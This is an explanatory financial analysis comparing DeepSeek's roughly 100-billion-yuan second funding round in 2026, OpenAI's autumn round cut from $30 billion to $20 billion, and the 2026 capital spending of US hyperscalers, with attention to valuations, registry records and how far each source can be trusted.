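# DeepSeek's second 2026 funding round compared with OpenAI's reduced round and US hyperscaler capital spending

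## The three sums and the kinds of money they measure

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies, China's DeepSeek and America's OpenAI, were selling new shares to private investors. DeepSeek raised its target at least twice and by October 22 was close to securing about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), which drew on Reuters and Bloomberg. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's target fell from about $30 billion to about $20 billion. Both sums are small compared with the capital spending of the largest American data center companies. ICICI Bank Research, the research unit of an Indian bank, put the 2026 total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $729 billion, and expected more than $1 trillion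 from 2027.

It would be easy to read these as three entries in one ranking, but they differ in kind.

| Who | How much | Kind of sum | Period | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) | Money raised in one funding round | October 2026 | Reuters and Bloomberg, from unnamed people |
| OpenAI | Up to $20 billion, down from $30 billion | Money sought in one funding round | Autumn 2026 | Financial Times |
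| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $729 billion | Money spent on long-lived assets | The year 2026 | ICICI Bank Research |

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek became widely known at the start of 2025 with R1, an open-source model, and released its V4 models in 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Most of its revenue comes from businesses and developers who pay to connect their software to its models. Hindustan Times reported in *AI startup DeepSeek poised to reach $74 billion valuation* (2026) that the company wanted new money to fund research and development and to move into computing infrastructure.

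OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company after putting off plans to list on the stock market. It rents much of its computing power.

The five companies in the last row are hyperscalers, which build and run data centers on the largest scale. Meta uses its data centers mainly for its own services, while the other four also rent computing power to customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in $126 billion from this cloud business in the second quarter of 2026, 38% more than a year earlier, and they increasingly depend on AI companies as customers, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). When an AI company raises money and spends it on rented computing power, the cloud provider can use that revenue to build more data centers. Adding the three sums together could therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

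### How a funding round works

A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange raises money in funding rounds. In each round, it sells new shares to a group of investors. The company sets a target for how much to raise and negotiates a price. Investors then make commitments, which are promises to invest a given amount. Early commitments are often soft, meaning that an investor can usually reduce or withdraw them until both sides sign. At the close, the parties sign the deal and the money falls due. Large rounds often close in stages, with some investors paying weeks before others.

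Several figures for OpenAI's round can all be correct because they count the money at different stages. OpenAI set investors a deadline of Friday, October 30, and some of them cut their allocations, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). At that point the company had secured about $11 billion. A first payment of roughly that size had arrived by November 6, and people close to the deal expected the rest within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the amount raised at $15 billion. The $20 billion figure is therefore the most OpenAI may collect in this round, and the amount already in hand is lower.

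Investors also agree on what the whole company is worth. The pre-money valuation is its agreed value before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation includes that money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

share of the company sold = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

If a company raises $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion, its pre-money valuation was $90 billion and the new investors get 10% of the company. Someone who owned half the company before the round and bought no new shares now owns 45%. The earlier owners hold a smaller share of a company with $10 billion more in the bank.

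OpenAI's post-money valuation in the autumn round is $1.25 trillion, so raising the full $20 billion would mean selling 1.6% of the company. DeepSeek gave up a far larger share for a similar sum. *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the partnership through which investors joined the second round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and that the company's post-money valuation is about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Earlier press reports had put the final sum raised at about 105.5 billion yuan, which is 17.1% of that valuation. This is close enough to the registered stake to make the reported sum believable, but not to confirm the exact amount.

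A valuation is the price investors paid for each new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has paid that full amount, so OpenAI cannot spend its $1.25 trillion valuation, and it makes no sense to compare that figure with $729 billion of capital spending.

### Capital expenditure and how companies pay for it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. For a hyperscaler, this means land, buildings, power equipment, servers and the chips inside them. Capex excludes salaries, electricity bills and most of the cost of research. Money from a funding round can pay for any of these. DeepSeek can spend its 100 billion yuan on chips, engineers or rented servers, but only the chips would count as capex. When OpenAI rents computing power, the rent is normally an operating cost for OpenAI, while the servers were capex for whoever bought them.

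Listed companies usually publish a forecast of their capex for the year ahead, which investors call guidance. It is a plan, often given as a range, that companies revise during the year. Early in 2026 the guidance of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft came to around $650 billion for the year, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation that Axios published in *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Adding up guidance involves some judgment. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a figure for calendar 2026 has to combine parts of two yearly forecasts from each company.

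A company can pay for capex with cash from its operations, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. It can also draw on its savings, but only until they run out. The usual measure of how well operations cover capex is free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capex. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion a year and it spends $90 billion on capex, it has $10 billion of free cash flow left for dividends, share buybacks or paying down debt. If it spends $120 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to cover that gap with savings, borrowing or new shares. The business may be equally profitable in both cases.

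The hyperscalers used to pay for construction out of income but now rely increasingly on debt as well, though their balance sheets remain very strong, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025*. ComSoc Techblog's *AI infrastructure spending boom* cites a Bank of America projection that AI-related capex would take as much as 94% of operating cash flow by 2026, and reports that more than $75 billion of AI-linked corporate bonds were sold in two months. Some of the borrowing does not appear among the companies' own debts, typically because a separate company set up for one project borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company. SBI Funds, an Indian fund manager, argued in November that the sector's borrowing had grown large enough to push up long-term interest rates, as IANS reported in *India likely to benefit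 from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026).

So the $729 billion depends partly on outside investors too, mainly lenders. Unlike DeepSeek and OpenAI, the hyperscalers have very large incomes to borrow against.

### A single sum and a year's spending

The sums also cover different periods. The $729 billion of capex is one year's spending, and ICICI forecasts a larger amount for the next. A funding round brings in a single sum, which the company spends at its own pace. In a comparison with the hyperscalers' annual figure, DeepSeek's $15 billion would count as $5 billion if spread evenly over three years, or in full if spent within twelve months. DeepSeek has published no schedule, so any annual figure for it depends on an assumption about timing.

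A single round can badly understate what a company is able to spend in a year, and for OpenAI in 2026 it clearly does. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March, several times larger than the one it was struggling to fill in October. DeepSeek's second round came only about four months after its first. Both companies also have revenue.

### Yuan, dollars and dates

DeepSeek raises money in yuan, and journalists convert the figures to dollars. The October reports gave 100 billion yuan as $15 billion, which implies an exchange rate of 6.67 yuan to the dollar, and Yicai Global's valuation figures imply 6.71. At a rate of about 6.7, which fits both, 100 billion yuan is $14.9 billion and the later figure of 105.5 billion yuan is $15.7 billion.

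Rounding distorts the figures more than the exchange rate does. DeepSeek's first round, in June, was about 50 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) gave this as $7 billion, while Dina's *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (2026) gave $7.4 billion later the same month. Dividing the October figure of $15 billion by $7 billion makes the second round 2.1 times the first, but in yuan it was twice as large. The yuan figures are therefore safer for comparing DeepSeek's rounds with each other.

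Most of the remaining disagreement arises because the reports were published at different times. On October 8, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put the second round at 80 billion yuan or more. Two weeks later the figure was about 100 billion, and by November 20 Yicai Global was citing reports of 105.5 billion. These are successive estimates of the same round, so adding them together would double-count the money.

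### How far to trust each kind of source

Company filings and guidance are the strongest evidence. Companies listed in the United States must report their actual capital spending every quarter and face legal penalties for false accounts. Guidance is weaker because it covers money not yet spent, but it comes from the people who control the budget. The two funding rounds have no such evidence, since DeepSeek and OpenAI are private and publish no comparable accounts.

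Business registry records rank next. Chinese companies have to register changes in their ownership and capital, which is how the names of DeepSeek's new investors and their combined 17.3% stake became public. The filing does not give the sum raised. It lists registered capital instead, a nominal amount that bears little relation to what investors pay. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from around 16.5 million yuan to 19.9 million, an increase of about half a million dollars, in a round worth some $15 billion.

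For that sum there are only press reports based on unnamed people. Such reports can be reliable. Reuters cited two people familiar with DeepSeek's round, and CNBC confirmed the Financial Times report of OpenAI's lower target. But unnamed sources often have a stake in the deal, and its terms may still be changing when they talk to reporters. It is also hard to tell whether two news organizations relied on the same sources. Reuters could not at first verify Bloomberg's report of 100 billion yuan, as EconoTimes noted in *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan* (2026). Reports become less reliable when they are retold. 24/7 Wall St. got the $15 billion for OpenAI in mid-November through a post on X that credited CNBC, so that figure deserves less weight than the $11 billion that Bloomberg's own sources described.

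Analyst estimates rank last, although an analyst who adds up five companies' guidance produces a figure nearly as good as the guidance itself. Estimates are harder to compare when they cover different companies, and less reliable for years without guidance. In February, Patience estimated in *AI Capex 2026* (2026) that the same five hyperscalers would spend $660 billion to $690 billion that year. In October, the research firm TrendForce estimated $957 billion for 2026, but it counted nine companies, four of them Chinese, as EconoTimes reported in *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Analysts can also overestimate spending. At the end of October, several large technology firms announced capex figures or forecasts below what analysts had expected. ICICI's $729 billion estimate for 2026, a year then mostly over, is much more reliable than its $1 trillion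 estimate for the years after.

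## DeepSeek's second round: from 50 to about 100 billion yuan

For most of its history, DeepSeek took no outside investment and was funded by Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list the company on a stock exchange. DeepSeek began seeking outside investment in April 2026 and had closed its first round by the end of June.

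### The first round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June, which most reports round to 50 billion. 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) lists the investors and their contributions. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own. Tencent, the internet group that runs WeChat, paid about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund together paid about 5 billion. The games company NetEase, the online retailer JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital paid about 3 billion each. The smaller investment firms Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang Capital paid about 1.5 billion each, and China's National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about 980 million. These add up to 50.98 billion, so the list is probably complete.

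DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied nearly two fifths of the round with his own money, and outsiders supplied about 31 billion yuan. The outsiders accepted unusual terms. All except the national fund had to pay into entities that Liang holds, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, an American technology news site.

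Reports of the valuation mostly agree. TechNode, citing Reuters, gave 350 billion to 400 billion yuan post-money, which it converted to $49 billion to $56 billion. China Money Network gave $52 billion to $59 billion, which is the same yuan range at a different exchange rate. Only 刘's figure of around 330 billion yuan falls outside that range. Li (2026) noted in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, written for the trade paper Digitimes, that any of these valuations was enough to make DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup.

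### How the second round grew

Within weeks DeepSeek was talking to investors again. In July Bloomberg reported that it wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to 信報's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市* (2026). Dina's *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (2026) reported the same valuation in dollars, $71 billion, in mid-July. 刘 dates the start of the round to the same weeks but puts the original target at 50 billion yuan, which is compatible with Bloomberg's figure because that was a minimum.

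| Date (2026) | Sum in yuan | State of the round | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | At least 10 billion | Talks with new investors | Bloomberg |
| Early September | 50 billion | Near its end | Chinese financial press |
| October 6 | At least 80 billion | Close to secured | Bloomberg |
| October 22 | About 100 billion | Closing expected within days | Bloomberg and Reuters |
| October 30 | 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion) | Raised, from nearly 30 investors | The Information |
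| November 17 to 20 | None given | New shares registered | Business registry |

In early September, 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reported a nearly complete round of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion. On October 6, Bloomberg's sources said the round would be at least 80 billion yuan, and signed term sheets could bring the final amount close to 100 billion, as TechNode reported. A term sheet sets the price and amount before lawyers write the full contract, so these commitments were not yet final.

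Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's October 22 report, but two sources of its own gave the same sum that day and warned that the terms could still change, China Daily reported. The Wall Street Journal separately named Tencent and CATL as investors, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). By that evening, several newsrooms had reported the round and its rough size, though their sources may have overlapped.

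The final increase, from 100 billion to 105.5 billion yuan, is less certain. The Information obtained a breakdown of the round and published it in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times, citing people close to the deal, instead gave a range of 100 billion to 105.5 billion yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed any of this. Its news page carried no announcement on October 22, and Yicai Global wrote on November 20 that the company had still not disclosed the amount or other details. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also gave no clear answer about the investment vehicle when the registry records appeared. The closest thing to an official statement is the registry entry the company had to file.

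Reports that the round "doubled" can mean that DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion, or that the round was twice the size of June's. Both are roughly true. Money from outside investors grew more, from about 31 billion yuan in June to 105.5 billion in the autumn, or 3.4 times as much, because Liang supplied 20 billion yuan in June and, judging by the registry, practically nothing in the autumn.

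### What the registry records add

Registered capital gives no direct information about the sum raised, but it behaves much like a count of shares, and that makes it useful. DeepSeek's operating company had registered capital of 16.447 million yuan before the round and 19.919 million after it. The increase of 3.471 million is 21.1% of the old total. If all the new capital went to the round's investors at a single price, the money raised must be 21.1% of the pre-money valuation:

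3.471 million ÷ 16.447 million = 21.1%

105.5 billion yuan ÷ 21.1% = 500 billion yuan

The result almost exactly matches the pre-money valuation that the Chinese financial press reported in early September, when the round was half its final size and the registry entry did not exist. This agreement between an official ratio, a valuation reported in September and a total reported in October is much better evidence than three newspapers repeating the same number.

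It also shows that the widely quoted post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is slightly too high. The better figure is 605.5 billion, or about $90 billion, which is the sum of a 500 billion pre-money valuation and 105.5 billion of new money. With that much new money, a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion would require a pre-money valuation of 510 billion. But at that valuation, the registry ratio implies 107.6 billion of new money, more than anyone has reported. The higher figure may be an addition error, and the gap of under 2% matters little for any comparison.

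DeepSeek's valuation rose by 25% to 43% in a few months, from between 350 billion and 400 billion yuan after the June round to 500 billion yuan before the autumn round. This compares June's post-money valuation with the second round's pre-money valuation because both cover the same shares. Comparing the two post-money valuations would make the rise look much steeper, since the later one includes 105.5 billion yuan of new cash.

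The second-round investors bought in through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which Liang's side had set up in August and which now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. The registry lists each partner's share of Hangzhou Chengyan, and Tencent's is 9.5653%. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, as The Information reported, the partners together paid in about 104.5 billion.

That is about 1 billion yuan short of the reported total, and the registry shows a gap of the same size. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the partnership took up, and at the round's price the remaining shares would have cost about 980 million yuan. The National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about that much in June, when it was the only investor allowed to hold its shares directly, and The Information reported that it invested the same amount again. As an existing shareholder, it would not appear as a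 new one. No source identifies the fund as the buyer of the remaining shares, so this is an inference, but it would explain the gap to within rounding error.

The registry records subscribed capital, which investors have committed to pay but may not have paid yet. The partnership's own registered capital of 3.44 billion yuan is also a nominal figure, a thousand times its registered capital in DeepSeek, though it could easily be mistaken for the sum raised. The registry also doesn't show who is behind an investment fund listed as a single partner.

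### Who paid

The partnership's 32 members are 31 investors and a management company that Liang controls. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, lists the investors' percentages. Multiplying each percentage by a total of 104.5 billion yuan gives that investor's implied payment. The last column shows the figures that The Information published three weeks before the records became public.

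| Investor | Business | Share of the partnership | Implied payment (billion yuan) | Payment reported October 30 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Internet | 9.57% | 10.0 | 10 |
| CATL (three funds) | Batteries | 9.57% | 10.0 | 10, with its chairman |
| China Mobile | Telecoms, state-owned | 7.65% | 8.0 | 2 to 8 |
| CITIC Securities | Brokerage, state-owned | 7.65% | 8.0 | 2 to 8 |
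| Monolith | Venture capital | 7.17% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | Insurance, state-owned | 4.78% | 5.0 | 2 to 8 |
| Boyu Capital | Private equity | 3.35% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| China Telecom | Telecoms, state-owned | 2.87% | 3.0 | 2 to 8 |
| CICC (two vehicles) | Investment bank, state-owned | 1.91% | 2.0 | 2 to 8 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | Chipmaking | 1.60% | 1.7 | Not given |
| GigaDevice | Chip design | 1.43% | 1.5 | Not given |
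| Xiaohongshu | Social media | 0.96% | 1.0 | 1 to 3 |

Nearly all the implied payments are round numbers, which would be unlikely if the total were wrong. The sums for Monolith and Boyu match exactly. These results support The Information's account, which relied on a document that outsiders could not see.

Tencent and CATL led both rounds. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan each time, and the CATL side doubled its contribution from 5 billion to 10 billion. By the same calculation, the food-delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo and the appliance maker Midea invested about 3 billion yuan each, the electronics manufacturer Luxshare 2.9 billion, NetEase 2.5 billion, the travel company Trip.com 1.5 billion and the carmaker Geely 1 billion. JD.com, which invested in June, is not among the 31.

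The chipmakers' investments are less clear. The Information named CXMT, China's main producer of memory chips, along with CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, and the contract manufacturer SMIC, but gave no amounts. A fund affiliated with SMIC appears in the registry with about 1.7 billion yuan. CXMT does not appear under its own name but may have invested through one of the funds, since 杨 reports that DeepSeek made some industrial companies invest through a professional fund manager even after it had accepted them. A fund linked to GigaDevice, for instance, paid in about 3.5 billion yuan in addition to GigaDevice's own 1.5 billion.

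The registry lists 31 investors, but far more companies have a financial interest in DeepSeek because one investor can hold money from many others. Monolith's 7.5 billion yuan, for example, came through a fund in which 13 listed companies had money, 杨 found. They include the video site Bilibili, the bubble-tea chain Mixue, the miner Zijin and the AI chip designer MetaX.

Investors from the first round had priority, according to Yang's sources, and DeepSeek also looked for companies it could work with. Some of the internet platforms on the investor list plan to do business with it. This is quite unlike a venture round led by one or two financial firms. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money, well ahead of state investors and private investment firms.

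### State money and control

State investors supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first, according to The Information's breakdown. The individual investments are consistent with both percentages. The only state investor in the June round was the national AI fund, whose 980 million yuan was 1.9% of 51 billion. In the second round, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, CICC and the funds linked to China Life and SMIC together hold 26.5% of the partnership. Adding the national fund's direct investment brings the state share of the whole round to 27%.

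The state's share depends on which investors count as part of the state. Without the SMIC fund, it would be closer to 26%. It would be higher if public bodies are among the backers of several of the other private funds, as they may be. In early September, the Chinese press named state investors from the city of Hefei as newcomers to the round, but no Hefei entity appears among the 31 partners, so those investors either did not take part or invested through a fund.

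State investors' share of the funding rose from 2% to 27%, but the ownership figures do not suggest a change in who runs the company. State investors paid about 28.5 billion yuan for just under 5% of a company worth 605.5 billion, and most of that stake carries no vote. As 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the second round, like the first, separated investment from voting rights. Liang's management company contributed 0.0001% of the partnership's capital but manages the partnership as general partner, and Liang owns 99% of that company. Press estimates put his total holding in DeepSeek, direct and indirect, at about 67.4%.

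杨 was told that at least one state-backed fund stayed out because its own rules forbade it to invest through such a structure. The other state investors went ahead without a say in the company's decisions. Even without votes, the state has influence over Liang. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and connections that DeepSeek could use, and a company that hopes to list in Shanghai needs the approval of state bodies.

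### Why DeepSeek doubled the round

Unnamed sources gave three reasons for the increase. Bloomberg's sources cited investor demand, which surged after DeepSeek released its latest model. The Information's sources cited the rising price of Nvidia chips and a wish for reserves in case the AI industry turns out to be a bubble.

There is good evidence for the demand. The term sheets signed in early October far exceeded the original target. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted and rejected some would-be investors, and that others asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that the terms were not negotiable. Investors also received rather little information about the company. DeepSeek could treat investors this way only because it had more of them than it needed.

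The new model may not be the main cause of that demand, though. In late September, between the reports of 50 billion and 80 billion yuan, Liang told investors that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, more than double the figure a few months earlier, and that customers had stayed after price increases. Investors also knew that DeepSeek might go public within about a year, which could let them sell at a profit. According to Yang, many also wanted to support Chinese AI models. Some bidders withdrew once they calculated their likely return after taxes and fees, so demand was probably weaker among those who cared only about profit.

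Demand only partly explains why the round grew. A company with too many buyers can raise its price, sell more shares or turn some buyers away. DeepSeek kept its pre-money valuation at 500 billion yuan and sold more shares. At that valuation, raising 50 billion yuan would have given new investors 9.1% of the company, while raising 105.5 billion gave them 17.4%. Owners do not normally give up another 8% or so of their company just because someone offers to buy it. DeepSeek may have held the price down to leave room for a gain at the listing, but the size of the round suggests that it wanted the money.

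Over the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose 27%, from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to two people cited by The Information. That is more than five times what such a server costs in most countries, because American export controls keep these chips scarce in China. If DeepSeek had meant to spend all of its original 50 billion yuan on such servers, it would have needed about 63 billion to buy the same number in October. Higher chip prices can therefore account for about 13 billion of the extra 55 billion yuan, or less if DeepSeek always meant to spend part of the money on other things. They could account for more if DeepSeek expected prices to keep rising and wanted to buy early.

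The wish for a reserve could explain the remaining gap, but it could explain a gap of any size. The worry behind it arose after shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers that had already listed, fell sharply, partly because early investors sold as soon as the rules let them. A company whose listed rivals are losing value has reason to raise money while investors still offer it, and raising twice as much at an unchanged price would be consistent with that caution. The explanation is plausible but untested, because no one outside DeepSeek knows how much of the 105.5 billion yuan it intends to leave unspent.

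DeepSeek wants to spend the money on research, computing infrastructure, and keeping and hiring staff, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Keeping staff had become urgent because ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors had hired away some of its researchers. But DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September and was looking for 150 more. Even if it paid all of these roughly 450 people 10 million yuan a year, the annual payroll would be about 4.5 billion yuan, a small part of the round. Nearly all the rest must be for computing power or for the reserve.

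Another registry filing, on November 24, is weak evidence that DeepSeek may expect to run more of its own infrastructure. The company added two classes of telecommunications services to its permitted lines of business, along with the import and export of goods and technology, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). One of the two classes covers services built on data center space, network nodes and bandwidth. However, Chinese companies often register activities long before they start them, and DeepSeek would still need licenses to offer these services.

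### Preparations for a listing in Shanghai

DeepSeek was preparing to go public throughout the second round. In July it was already talking to accountants and banks. It wanted its accounts finished by the end of December, which it had to do before applying for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It would then apply at the end of the year or in early 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*.

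In September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. The bank had begun due diligence but had not yet signed an agreement to coach DeepSeek for the listing, a formal stage before the application. A source later confirmed the hiring to the newspaper 每日经济新闻, according to 郑. In late September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse.

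CITIC Securities is also one of the largest investors in the second round, with about 8 billion yuan. It will advise on the sale of shares in a company of which it owns about 1.3%, so it gains if they sell at a high price. A bank with such a stake knows the company well and has backed its judgment with money, but its valuation is not an independent guide for future buyers.

Bloomberg reported in October that DeepSeek plans to restructure now that the round is finished. That will probably include converting the operating company from a limited liability company to a joint-stock company, the only kind that can list in China. According to the latest press reports, DeepSeek will submit its prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The accounts are due only in late December, so even a small delay would push the application into the new year. Bloomberg's sources had already cautioned in July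 that the timing would depend on the market and the company's results.

A listing would end the five-year lock on the June investors' shares early, though stock exchange rules would still delay their sales. For everyone else, it would matter mainly because a STAR Market prospectus must include audited accounts and a history of the company's share sales. If DeepSeek files one, outsiders will be able to see for the first time how much it raised in 2026, at what price, and how it has used the money.

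## OpenAI's autumn round: from $30 billion to $20 billion

OpenAI lowered its share price in the autumn and still found fewer buyers than it wanted, seven months after completing what was then the largest funding round by any private company. In the same weeks, DeepSeek kept its share price steady and sold about twice as many shares as it had first planned.

### The $122 billion round of March

OpenAI announced most of that round in February and closed it on March 31 with $122 billion in commitments, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI says Amazon promised $50 billion, the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion. Microsoft and about two dozen others also took part, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Amazon made $35 billion of its share depend on later conditions, so not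 all of the money arrived at once.

Amazon and Nvidia together promised $80 billion, about two thirds of the round. Both are also OpenAI's suppliers. Amazon rents it computing power, and Nvidia makes most of the chips it uses. The suppliers' share was somewhat higher counting Microsoft, which also rents computing power to OpenAI and did not disclose its contribution.

A supplier has a reason to invest in OpenAI that a pension fund lacks, because some of the money comes back as sales. If Nvidia invests $1 billion and OpenAI spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets shares in OpenAI and $1 billion of revenue for only what the chips cost to make. It can therefore accept a share price that a purely financial investor would find too high, so the $852 billion valuation is a weaker guide to what financial investors would have paid in March.

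The autumn round has depended much more on financial investors. The Financial Times named the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, SoftBank, and the American investment firms Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz as expected participants, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia is on that list.

### How the price and the target fell

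OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and at first expected to go public in 2026. By September it was sounding out private investors instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported in mid-September that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

| Date (2026) | Sum sought | Valuation | State of the round | Origin of the figures |
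|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Not given | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted | Early talks | Press reports |
| September 29 | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | Target becomes public | Bloomberg |
| October 22 | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI lowers the price | Press reports |
| October 30 | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Deadline for investors | Financial Times |
| November 6 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion paid | Bloomberg and Reuters |
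| December 1 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI extends the deadline | Financial Times |

On October 22, OpenAI lowered its valuation by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and kept its target of raising $30 billion. Eight days later it cut the target by a third, to $20 billion, without changing the valuation.

Investors in a private round must name a final amount by the deadline so that the company can allocate shares and lawyers can draw up contracts. OpenAI's deadline came at the end of a bad week for AI shares, and some investors committed less than they had earlier indicated. The Financial Times reported that the first close would probably raise less than $20 billion. Dina noted that the Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. Both reports fit the figure of about $11 billion in commitments, which is 37% of the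 original target and 55% of the reduced one. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* cites a person familiar with the deal as saying that the round remained open and its terms could still change.

Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round, and the Financial Times expected the Emirati investors, including the state-backed MGX, to be the largest backers. As part of the deal, OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. If OpenAI used the option, the Emirates could become both an investor and a supplier, as Amazon and Nvidia were in March.

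OpenAI also planned to sell shares later, at the same $1.25 trillion valuation, to wealthy individuals and to family offices, which manage rich families' money. It had reason to expect demand, having raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks in March. By December, however, one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had expressed interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes this experience to several advisers, but the Financial Times account came from only one. That account suggests the offer to individuals was unlikely to fill the gap quickly.

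### What had closed by early December

SoftBank and MGX were among the investors who supplied the first $11 billion on November 6, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). That left up to $9 billion to come.

By December 1, OpenAI had extended the period for commitments. The Financial Times, which spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising, still put the amount secured in the first close at about $11 billion and reported difficulty in attracting the rest. Three days later, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) still described the company as struggling to reach $20 billion.

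The $15 billion figure that 24/7 Wall St. reported in mid-November is hard to fit into this sequence. It may include $4 billion that investors had promised but not yet paid, or it may be wrong. OpenAI still had $5 billion to $9 billion left to raise, depending on whether those promises exist.

### The lower price and the "down round" label

The cut in OpenAI's target is easy to mistake for a fall in the company's value. A target determines how many shares a company tries to sell, while the pre-money valuation determines the price of each one. Since $1.25 trillion is a post-money figure, asking for less new money at that valuation slightly raises the price per share:

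$1,250 billion − $30 billion = $1,220 billion pre-money

$1,250 billion − $20 billion = $1,230 billion pre-money

The difference is 0.8%, which is too small to matter to an investor. OpenAI made the significant cut on October 22, when it lowered its asking valuation from $1.4 trillion. No one had bought shares in the round at that valuation.

In a down round, a company sells new shares for less than investors paid in the previous round. Measured the same way as DeepSeek's, OpenAI's valuation rose 44%, from $852 billion after the March round to $1,230 billion before the autumn one. Shares issued to employees in between would make the gain per share somewhat smaller. Even so, the label "almost a down round" does not fit, because OpenAI would have had to lower its autumn price by another 31% to return to the March level. The label makes sense only compared with the $1.5 trillion the company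 had hoped for.

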